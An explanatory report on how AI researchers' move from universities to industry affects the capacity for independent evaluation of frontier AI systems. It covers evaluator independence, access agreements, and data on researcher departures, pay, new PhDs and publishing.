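# The move of AI researchers to industry and the capacity for independent evaluation

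## What independent evaluation is and what it requires

Over the past two decades, much artificial intelligence (AI) research has moved from universities to companies. An early sign came in March 2013, when Google bought the start-up DNNresearch. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, had founded it the year before with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation* recounts that in 2012 the three entered an image-recognition contest with a program that identified objects in millions of pictures more accurately than its competitors did.

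The two students left for Google. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), Hinton would divide his time between Google and his university research, and the deal would also support his graduate students. Google had already given his group $600,000. The chair of his department called the sale a great opportunity for the department. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which follows 42,000 AI researchers through US Census records, describes the sale as an early signal that AI research was leaving universities for firms with more computing power.

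Companies now build nearly all frontier systems, meaning AI models among the most capable at a given time and the software around them. A hospital or ministry that wants to know whether such a system is safe must rely mostly on the company's claims, unless someone else has the skill, resources and permission to examine it. Universities are an obvious candidate, but whether they can still do this work depends on what it involves.

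### Evaluation, audit and who does the testing

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what somebody can make it do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published before changing its name in February 2025, describes the main methods. Software can put a large set of questions to a model and grade the answers. The model can work as an agent, taking many steps by itself on a task such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Experts can try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials can compare volunteers who use it with volunteers who have only internet search. The institute expected a quick automated round to take a few days and the most in-depth evaluations to take several weeks.

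An audit is an evaluation that checks a developer's claims or practices against a standard and reports a finding. A university team that measures how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice has evaluated the chatbot. To audit it, the team also needs a standard to compare the result with, such as a published promise or a legal limit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such auditing as requiring deep access to non-public information. They acknowledge that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria yet exists for frontier systems. An auditor therefore has to assemble criteria from regulations, industry practice and the company's own commitments.

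Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The developer's own staff can test that claim with access to every log and tool, but they work for a company that wants to release the model. A contractor can test it too, but the developer chooses and pays the contractor and can hire someone else next time. An outside evaluator neither works for the developer nor answers to it. Companies sometimes call an internal audit team "independent" because it is separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues rightly reject that label.

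The contractor is in a position similar to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A bank that failed to get the top rating for its securities from one agency went to another that would give it, and the ratings stopped reflecting the risk.

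The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the case in saying that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Brundage and colleagues describe a body of third-party work that draws mostly on public information and publicly available products. They call this work valuable but insufficient, and its shortcoming is a lack of depth.

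The choice of test also matters. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, lists both confirming a developer's evaluations and adding independent methods as uses of third-party assessment. Rerunning the company's virus test can show that the company reported its score honestly, but not that the test was a good one.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Independent evaluation is evaluation by people whom the developer neither employs nor controls, and who are free to publish what they find. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, also require independence from infrastructure suppliers, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the continuity to keep evaluating over time. But lacking the computers to run tests is a different problem from being beholden to somebody, and it needs a different remedy. It is clearer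 to treat the ability to test as a matter of capacity and to use "independence" only for who has power over the evaluator. A developer can gain that power through the evaluator's income, access to the system, control of publication, or the evaluator's hopes of a job.

A familiar threat to an evaluator's independence is income from the developer it evaluates. In September 2026 more than 100 people, including Hinton, signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers. Under its terms, a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that a flat fee does not remove the problem, because the evaluator may still suspect that its next contract depends on a favorable report. In other fields,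 a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of the firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor would struggle to stay below that threshold.

Control over access gives a developer influence even when it doesn't pay the evaluator, because it decides who sees what and for how long. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so that the developer cannot narrow them once the evaluator finds something worrying. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over the evaluator's notes and records. Developers can also grant less access than they promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026, but finds that they provide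 less than the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged in September.

Its rival Anthropic went further in October, when it began to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had objected to the plan in September on the grounds that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. A company can likewise revoke any access it grants voluntarily.

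Whoever controls publication decides whether anyone else learns the result. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators generally work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that some developers do not disclose even the evaluator's name. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows redaction if it is brief and protects only such things as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

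Job prospects are the hardest of these to police, and the movement of researchers into industry makes them matter more. In December 2025 the Forum, which the non-profit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs, issued a standard called AEF-1 (Transluce, *Governance*). The standard includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left a company or have an offer pending. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the form was still "No".

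METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but the question was too narrow to cover them. He notes that the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A similar rule would cover someone who left recently, but not a doctoral student who wants an offer and doesn't have one yet.

### Three hard cases

The word "controls" in the definition has to cover a financial stake in the outcome. Otherwise, a computer science professor who owns shares in a developer would count as independent when she tests its model, even if her results might affect the value of her shares, because the developer does not employ her and cannot alter or block her paper.

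Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this. Kalkar and colleagues endorse the AEF-1 rule, which recuses anyone who holds direct equity in the company or has an immediate family member who does. Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor and let others take part if they disclose their holdings, because so many experts own such shares that a full ban might leave too few people to do the work. Former employees of private companies also often cannot sell their shares at short notice. The compromise seems workable. Under it, the professor may advise a team that someone else leads if she discloses her shares, but a test that she leads does not count as independent. Hinton, after the sale, would have been ruled out before the question of shares arose, because he was an insider for Google's systems regardless of his title in Toronto.

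The next case is a non-profit that receives free credits to use a model that other customers pay for. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for the grant's term, but provider credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. The effect of losing the credits depends on what they provide. If the model is on public sale, a donor can pay for continued use, but if the credits come with something nobody can buy, such as access to the model before release, losing them ends the work. The non-profit is independent in the first case if it discloses the credits, while in the second it is independent only for as long as the developer tolerates it, and it should tell its readers so.

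Taxpayers fund a government institute that tests under a confidentiality agreement, so its funding doesn't threaten its independence, but limits on what it can publish might. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default. A summary from the AI Security Institute in London notes that the Canadian paper allows an exception for details, such as biological or cyber datasets, that could help an attacker. An agreement to withhold such details is compatible with independence if the institute remains free to publish its conclusions and the developer cannot veto them. An institute that reports only to ministers is partly independent, because its government may learn a great deal but everyone else has to take the government's word instead of the company's.

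### The five inputs

Evaluation capacity consists of people, compute, access, legal permission and money.

Evaluators need more than skill at building models. Kalkar and colleagues list adversarial testing, data analysis, interviewing and knowledge of the field where the system will be used. They also say that few people are currently qualified, and that many of them work at the frontier companies.

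Compute means processing power. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, and people measure it in GPUs, GPU-hours or dollars. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model and gradually adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve. In inference, the chips use the trained model's weights to compute an answer to a user's question. Many tests need only inference, but some also need a little training, for instance to find out whether extra training brings out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

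Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect or alter the weights and the model's internal activity. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it this way on their own machines, but the developers of the most capable models do not release the weights.

Having access to a model does not guarantee legal permission to test it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith testers from both.

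Funding pays for the other requirements, and it must be continuous because an evaluation of last year's model provides little information about this year's. Philanthropy has provided some of the money, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient.

A group that has one input may still lack the others. In an international testing exercise in 2025, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and contributed to the analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan researchers ran any of the models. The institute had the people, but it is unclear from the exercise whether it could have repeated the work alone.

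### The argument that scrutiny is failing

The case for alarm about the universities runs as follows.

1. The people able to audit frontier systems have left the universities.
2. Universities lack the compute.
3. Universities lack the access that audits need.
4. No other independent body makes up the loss.

Therefore independent scrutiny of frontier systems is failing.

An audit needs people, compute and access, so a total lack of any one would stop a university from doing it. Refuting the premise that universities lack one of these would not refute the other two. But each lack is a matter of degree, and a shortage that rules out one test may not affect another. The conclusion also depends on the premise that no other body has taken over the work. If one has, the work has moved out of the universities but is still being done.

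A falling academic share of AI researchers would not establish the premise about people, because in a fast-growing field the share can fall while the number of academics rises. The best builders of models are also not necessarily the best testers. It would count against the premise if enough people with the relevant skills still held university posts and steadily produced competent audits.

The relevant figures on compute are the costs of actual tests compared with an ordinary research budget. If the tests that matter cost little compared with training a model, the premise that universities lack the compute for independent evaluation is false, no matter how far they have fallen behind in training.

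Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) states the access premise strongly, arguing that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while some of the worst risks may arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. Apollo tests models for a living and has been working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. Serious faults that outsiders found with public access or in open-weight models would count against the premise, especially faults that the developer had missed or denied. Developers could also weaken the premise by giving academics the deeper access on terms that let them publish.

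A long list of other organisations would be a weak counterexample if they all depended on the goodwill of the same few companies. A better one would be a non-profit, government institute or commercial firm that has all five inputs, passes the tests of independence, and has kept its access after publishing a finding the developer disliked.

"Failing" is also ambiguous. It can mean that scrutiny has declined, which would require evidence that universities once did this work for the leading systems of their day. It can also mean that scrutiny is inadequate for today's systems, which could be true even if it was never better. The second meaning is the one that matters to a hospital deciding whether to use a system.

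## How many AI researchers have moved to industry

Until recently, poor data made it hard to tell how many of the people able to audit frontier systems had left universities. Most earlier studies relied on surveys or on the employers that authors list on their papers. Researchers who join a company usually publish less, so many disappear from publication records soon after they move. In March 2026, Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by linking papers to payroll records.

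### From papers to payrolls

The team started with Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of academic papers that lists each author's name and institution. It doesn't include birth dates or home addresses, which the US Census Bureau normally needs to identify someone, so the team searched Census files for people with each author's name who lived within 50 miles of the institution. When several people matched, the team looked for one who was on the institution's payroll within two years of the paper's date, using job records from state unemployment insurance, which cover more than 95% of private-sector employment. The team could then follow that person's jobs and earnings even if they never published again.

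The method identified 63% of author-paper pairs. It misses people who live far from the institution on their papers, and it works less well for the 16% of authors whose first or last name appears only as an initial. But the success rate hardly changed over the two decades, so these gaps should affect the trend less than the totals.

Akcigit and colleagues count someone as an AI researcher if the field they publish in most is AI or one of six related fields, such as computer vision or data science. They place a researcher in academia if the researcher's best-paid job is at a college, university or business school, and in industry otherwise. A professor who earns more from a company than from her university therefore counts as an industry researcher.

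By that measure, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The head counts show that universities did not empty out as industry's share grew.

| Period | AI researchers in industry | AI researchers in academia | Industry share, AI | Industry share, all scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 48% | 43% |
| 2005–2009 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 53% | 47% |
| 2010–2014 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 59% | 51% |
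| 2015–2019 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 65% | 54% |
| 2020–2021 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 65% | 58% |

The head counts are the study's own rounded figures, and the shares are calculated from them. These shares differ slightly from the annual shares, partly because anyone who changed sector within a period is counted in both. The number of AI researchers in academia more than tripled, while the number in industry grew more than sixfold. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%, so people outside industry still wrote most of them.

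The last column shows that industry's share of scientists across all fields rose by about 14 percentage points, compared with 17 in AI. Much of the shift towards industry is therefore common to the sciences and needs an explanation other than AI companies hiring from computer science departments.

The study's definition of a researcher may partly explain the rise in industry's share. Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper and describe no point at which they stop counting them. A student who published a few papers in 2005 and has written insurance software ever since would still count as an industry researcher in 2019. As such people accumulate, industry's share rises even if no professor leaves for industry.

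Most of the people in industry did not leave a university job to go there. Over the whole period, the study found 28,000 people in industry and 20,500 in academia, but only 42,000 people in total, so about 6,500 must have worked in both. The other 21,500 in industry never appear with a university as their main employer. Some of them were probably graduate students whose stipends do not appear in the insurance records. Even so, industry seems to have grown mainly by hiring people at the start of their careers.

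"Industry" here means every employer outside higher education, including hospitals and non-profits. An evaluator at the non-profit METR, for example, would count as having gone to industry. The 68% therefore doesn't measure the share of researchers who work for AI developers, and it could include people who do the independent testing that is supposed to be in decline.

### Who leaves, and for what pay

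Akcigit and colleagues also found that the share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from about 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% in the early 2020s. In an academic workforce of 12,000, the later rate means roughly 400 departures a year. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later, so a fair number may have returned to academia.

Young researchers account for most of the increase. Among those under 40, the annual rate of moves to industry rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Among older researchers it reached only 1.1%.

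That sixfold difference should be interpreted carefully because the data include doctoral students who work as teaching or research assistants. A student who publishes, graduates and takes a company job counts as having left academia, although universities have always trained more students than they could employ. Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge that students and adjunct teachers make up a growing share of the academics in their data, and suggest this as one reason average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation. The rate among researchers over 40 better measures the loss of established staff. It was low in 2021 but had been rising.

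The study's account of where people went quickly became outdated. After 2017, the rate at which researchers under 40 left for "incumbent" firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design used in today's large language models, in 2017. Akcigit and colleagues argue that large firms had the data and computers to exploit it.

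But a company counts as an incumbent only if it is at least 20 years old and has at least 1,000 employees. OpenAI (founded in 2015), Anthropic (2021) and Facebook (2004) were all too young to qualify. Google, founded in 1998, would have turned 20 in 2018, so if the study measured age year by year, part of the jump may come from Google being reclassified as an incumbent. The finding that talent flowed to old giants rather than newcomers is therefore weak evidence about a market in which OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading recruiters.

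Pay for top AI researchers has risen much faster in industry than in academia. At the 99th percentile, an AI researcher in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Pay at the same percentile in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year. The real gap is probably wider, because the records include share options only once an employee exercises them and leave out later gains.

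For scientists in general, the pay gap at the 99th percentile grew by 75%. So the move of researchers to industry is common across the sciences, but the sharp rise in top pay is particular to AI.

However, few people earn close to $1.9 million. At the 90th percentile, 2021 earnings were about $517,000 in industry and $186,000 in academia. Three years after leaving for industry, a typical researcher earned 63% more than a comparable one who had moved between universities. That difference is large, but not so large that universities can't keep any researchers.

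All of these figures predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The evidence on pay since then comes mostly from press reports about exceptional offers. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) describes salaries in the high six figures, and sometimes seven, for new PhDs. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. These figures don't show what a typical AI researcher now earns, but they suggest that the gap at the top has kept widening.

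Some academics take industry money without leaving their universities. The share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside higher education was 9.9% between 2001 and 2016 and 11.5% between 2017 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues consider this an undercount, because consulting fees usually go on a tax form that their records don't include. The second employer could be a hospital or a bank, but a professor who works for an AI developer is still counted as an academic despite not being independent in evaluating that developer's systems.

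### Who the companies choose

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested how much a success in academic publishing attracts companies to a researcher. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores and rejected papers as well as accepted ones, to compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. The sample was about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020.

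Having a paper accepted raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest among students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorate). An accepted paper made male students more likely to join the big firms and female students more likely to take tenure-track jobs, which are university posts that can become permanent.

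The comparison assumes that the referees' scores capture most of the differences between the two groups. If they do, the firms are using academic conferences as a cheap way to find talent early. Consistent with this, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used an open database of publications and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry.

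A head count of the academics who leave understates what universities have lost, because those who leave have more citations and conference papers than average. However, researchers earn these far more for new methods than for careful testing of someone else's product.

### New doctorates

The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published in April 2026. The report's summary states that the share going to industry stayed flat and all of the growth went to academia, which challenges the prevailing account of a "brain drain". The figures come from the Computing Research Association's survey of computing departments in the two countries.

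The summary is close to right but garbled, as the numbers behind its charts make clear.

| New AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total in the three sectors | 362 | 442 |
| Industry share of the three sectors | 77% | 65% |
| Industry share of all graduates in the survey | 70.7% | 62.75% |

Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia, 8 to industry and 6 to government, so academia took more than four-fifths of the growth. The number going to industry stayed nearly flat, and industry's share fell. The number going to academia nearly doubled, and academia's share rose by half. Stanford HAI mistakenly writes that academia's share nearly doubled.

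Stanford HAI also gives two figures for the share of graduates who went into industry in 2024, 65% in the text and 62.75% in a chart. Both are correct because they are based on different totals. The 65% is 288 of the 442 graduates who took jobs in the three sectors, and the 62.75% is 288 of about 459, which includes some 17 more people who were self-employed, unemployed or in the survey's "other" category.

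The peak of 77% in 2022 uses the narrower total, so comparing it with 62.75%, which uses the wider one, overstates the fall at more than 14 points. The fall is 12 points on the narrower total. On the wider total it is 8 points, based on an earlier Stanford figure of 70.7% for 2022 quoted by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). The choice of total also affects the growth rate. If 280 people were 70.7% of the 2022 graduates, there were about 396 graduates that year, so the rise to 459 was 16%, not 22%.

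The number of new AI PhDs going to academia has recovered, whichever total is used. In 2010, 76 went to industry and 72 to academia. After that, fewer than 85 a year went to academia through 2022, and only 42 in 2015, while the number going to industry nearly quadrupled. In 2024, 145 went to academia, the most in the series.

The reason is harder to determine. More graduates may have wanted academic careers, or companies may have stopped increasing their hiring of new PhDs as universities produced more of them. The figures fit both explanations, but only the first would suggest that academia has become better at competing.

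These numbers are also small and depend heavily on what counts as an AI doctorate. Under a broader definition that includes computer programming and applied mathematics, American universities alone awarded about 6,000 "AI software-related" PhDs in 2024.

University computing departments were growing too. Stanford HAI counts 6,683 academic staff in computer science, computer engineering and information at US and Canadian universities in 2024–25, nearly two-thirds of them in tenure-track posts. The Computing Research Association projects 7,501 by 2026–27, with tenure-track posts making up 501 of the 818 additional positions. The figures cover all of computing, so they don't show how many of these people work on AI, and they can't be compared with earlier editions because the method changed.

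The projection may also be too hopeful. Some years ago, Inside Higher Ed reported on a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that attributed the shortage of AI professors to slow hiring. According to the study, AI experts still wanted academic careers, but universities had not created posts fast enough to keep up with the growth in students. The number of students majoring in computer science at four-year American universities has since fallen, by 11% between 2024 and 2025, which weakens the usual argument for hiring more people to teach them.

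### Departing professors

Counts of new graduates don't include professors who leave their universities. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* summarises the standard historical figures on these departures, which come from the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin. They found 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, of whom 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. Departures became more frequent as deep learning grew popular, and they were concentrated in the top-ranked computer science departments.

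Gofman and Jin counted 211 departures over 15 years, or about 14 a year. The Census data imply a much higher figure, about 400 a year, mainly because Akcigit and colleagues counted everyone on a university payroll who had published mostly in AI, while Gofman and Jin counted professors. A professor's departure has wider effects than a student's graduation, since a professor trains the next group of students and decides what a laboratory works on.

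Professors appear to have started leaving for industry faster in 2026. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese account of reporting by the American technology publication The Information, lists several who had left by July. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who have both worked on testing whether models are trustworthy, joined Meta. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply during the year and that he expected most colleagues now on leave to stay in industry.

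There is no careful count of this wave comparable to Gofman and Jin's. In a rough tally relayed by 爱范儿, The Atlantic counted more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies as of the summer of 2026. That total includes people who left academia in earlier years, as well as people who still hold their university posts.

The 80 in the tally are a small fraction of the profession. If all of them had come from computing departments in North America, they would equal about 2% of the tenure-track staff there, but they come from many subjects. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that the Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman moved to OpenAI, and that since May Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs. In September the dean of Stanford's business school said she worried about losing staff to the AI companies. Two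 of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, would be away for the year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

The researchers moving to industry come from different subjects, which matters for independent evaluation because an economist can judge a company's claims about jobs better than a machine-learning engineer can. If that economist now works for the company, independent evaluation loses their expertise, but no count of AI researchers includes them.

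AI researchers move to industry for resources as well as money. 爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, wanted the data, computing power and budget that safety research on frontier systems requires. Chandar and Frazier (2026), who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, have watched friends and colleagues leave both universities. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, they point out that researchers inside the companies use models months ahead of anything the public can try. A university would find it hard to make up for that difference with a higher salary for someone who studies what the newest systems can do.

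### How the figures fit together

Industry's share of AI researchers has grown and well-known professors are leaving universities, but universities are also hiring more new PhDs than before. These trends can all be true at once because they concern different groups of people.

A hypothetical department has ten AI professors and no vacancies. One of its best-known members leaves for Anthropic, and the university responds by hiring three people who have just finished their doctorates. That same summer, six of the department's other graduates join technology companies. The department has gained two professors overall and a record number of new PhDs have gone into academia, but industry has gained seven people. The department has also lost the person who knew most about frontier systems, and her successors may need years to build a comparable group.

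Nationally, industry took about two new AI PhDs in 2024 for every one who went to academia, so its share of the total could keep rising even in academia's best year on record. The *AI Index* is right that young researchers are still entering academia. But this doesn't resolve worries about a brain drain, because a survey of first jobs misses departures by people who finished their doctorates ten years ago. The figures also include only people who graduated by 2024, so they don't cover what happened in 2026.

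Of the 2024 graduates, 145 took academic jobs, but Stanford HAI does not separate tenure-track posts from postdoctoral ones, which typically last two or three years. It expects postdoctoral posts to grow fastest over the next two years, though this can be true only in percentage terms, since tenure-track posts make up most of the projected increase. If many of the 145 are postdocs, they have put off the choice between academia and industry until 2026 or 2027, when the companies are recruiting hard. Miserocchi and colleagues found that the pull of the big firms affects the careers of postdocs and students most.

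In 2021, 6.6% of researchers under 40 left academia. If the 145 left at that rate each year and none returned, roughly 42 would be gone after five years. The true number could be higher, because postdocs are less settled than the average researcher under 40, or lower, because the 6.6% includes students who left on graduating. With 42 gone, academia would still have about 103 of this cohort, more than it initially took from any year between 2010 and 2022.

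Postdocs can run evaluations well, and in many laboratories they and the students do most of the hands-on work. But a group that loses its trained people every two years spends much of its time teaching their replacements, which makes it hard to keep an evaluation programme going from one model to the next.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from North America, and the Census data cover only the United States. The broadest international data again come from Miserocchi and colleagues, who used profiles on an online professional network to trace about 150,000 computer science authors. Among those with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020. The share at the six big technology firms rose from 5% to 11%, so most of the PhDs outside academia in 2020 were not at these firms.

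This sample is worldwide but uneven. About 45% of the authors had lived or worked in the United States, while Germany, India, Britain, China and Canada each supplied between 3% and 6%. That share is implausibly low for China, which has one of the world's largest communities of AI researchers. A fall from 61% to 47% across the whole sample could also hide large differences between countries. The *AI Index* reports how many doctorates some countries outside the United States award in information and communication technology, including 1,218 in Britain and 1,004 in Germany in 2023, but not where the graduates went to work. For China and India, it doesn't report the number of graduates either.

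## What happens to open and independent work when researchers move

Researchers who leave a university for a company usually keep doing research, but outsiders see less of it. Akcigit and colleagues estimated the drop by tracking the papers and patents of people who changed jobs.

### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers who moved from one academic employer to another in the same period. A comparison with researchers who stayed in the same post would be misleading, because people who change jobs differ from those who stay. They may be more ambitious, for example, or their contracts may be running out.

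The team kept only leavers who had worked in academia for the four years before the move and outside it for the four years from then on, and limited the comparison group to people who stayed in academia for all eight years. They dropped the year just before each move, when people may be busy looking for a job, and used the year before that as the baseline. They then used a method called difference-in-differences to estimate how much the leavers' output had changed since the baseline, relative to that of academic movers of the same age in the same field and year.

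Suppose two researchers each publish two papers a year. One moves to another university and, by the third year after the move, publishes three a year. The other joins a company and by then publishes one. The second researcher's output has halved, but it is a third of what it would have been had it grown like the first's, so the calculation gives a fall of 67%. The study's headline figure of 65% likewise measures the gap that opened between the two groups. The drop in the output of researchers who joined companies, compared with their own earlier output, could be smaller or larger.

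| Outcome for AI researchers | Leavers at baseline | Relative change three years after the move | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.09 | −65% | −71% to −57% |
| Patents per year | 0.06 | +530% | about +120% to +1,700% |
| Chance of publishing any paper in a year | 65% | −30 points | −36 to −24 points |
| Chance of obtaining any patent in a year | 4% | +6 points | +4 to +8 points |

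The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Akcigit and colleagues report. They describe the 30-point fall in the chance of publishing as a one-third reduction, but 30 is nearly half of 65.

The 530% rise in patents is small in absolute terms because the baseline was only 0.06 patents a year. The increase would take the average leaver from one patent every 17 years to roughly one every two and a half years. If the comparison group's output had stayed level, the average leaver would have gained about a third of a patent a year and lost one and a third papers a year, or four papers lost for every patent gained.

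On the same assumption, about 35% of leavers would publish in a given year and 10% would obtain a patent. More than half would therefore do neither, compared with roughly a third before the move. Akcigit and colleagues describe a shift from open science to proprietary innovation, which includes the patents. Patents are still public documents, though, and much of leavers' work seems to produce no public document.

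The fall in papers grew from 25% in the year of the move to 49% a year later and 59% the year after that, probably because papers that people had started at their universities were still coming out at first. The fall had not clearly levelled off by the third year, so the long-run effect may be larger.

The two groups' publishing had followed similar paths in the years before the baseline, which supports the idea that the move itself reduced publishing. But leavers published 2.09 papers a year, against 3.39 in the comparison group, and earned about 37% less, which suggests that more of them were students or postdocs. Somebody who has given up on an academic career has less reason to publish wherever they go next. Some of the 65% probably reflects that loss of motive, and the study can't separate it from the effect of a company that won't let its staff publish.

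The sample also leaves out anyone who returned to academia within four years, so the results don't apply to a one-year secondment. Because the most recent moves in the sample were in 2018, the figures may not hold for someone joining a frontier developer in 2026.

### Influence, novelty and open tools

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) uses citations, which can distinguish major papers from minor ones in a way that paper counts cannot. It pairs each researcher who moved to industry with a similar one who stayed in academia, matched on field, output, citations and gender, and assigns the one who stayed a hypothetical departure date. Citations to the researchers who moved rose at first, but their advantage faded as they spent longer in industry.

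Comparing researchers who left with those who stayed has the weakness that Akcigit and colleagues set out to avoid, since people whose careers are already rising may be more likely to move. The two results are still compatible, because researchers may publish less after joining a company but, for a while, get more attention for what they do publish.

Akcigit and colleagues summarise the same group's later paper, on the "hoarding" of AI researchers, as showing that scholars who move to industry produce less novel work. That would be a serious loss for basic science, but it matters less for evaluation, where the most useful work is often an old test run carefully on a new model. A measure based on published papers also can't cover research that a company keeps to itself.

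Universities also produce open software. The Linux Foundation argues that departures to industry have created a crisis for open-source work, which can take many years. It cites Justin Cappos, who has built five of its projects over more than a decade at New York University. The foundation has a stake in this, and the history of AI tools doesn't entirely support its argument. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that the first deep learning frameworks came from universities, but Google and Facebook displaced them with TensorFlow and PyTorch, which they let anyone use.

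Companies publish and share work when it helps them. A popular free tool can attract customers and recruits, but a report that the company's own model fails a safety test is unlikely to do either. A company's willingness to share tools is therefore poor evidence that it will disclose faults.

Company and university authors also seem to choose different safety topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and focused less over time on problems that appear in use, such as bias. This doesn't show that the companies' papers are less honest, but the shift matters to organizations such as hospitals, which care how a model behaves once their staff are using it.

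### Losing output and losing independence

A career move can reduce how much a researcher publishes without making her less independent, or the reverse. A professor who leaves to work for METR, the non-profit evaluator, may publish less because she writes reports instead of journal papers, but she can still test models independently. One who joins a developer may keep publishing excellent tests of its models, but she is no longer independent. One who joins a bank may stop testing models altogether without acquiring any stake in the results.

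The 65% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much independent evaluation has disappeared, because it includes the METR evaluator as a loss and leaves out the developer's productive employee.

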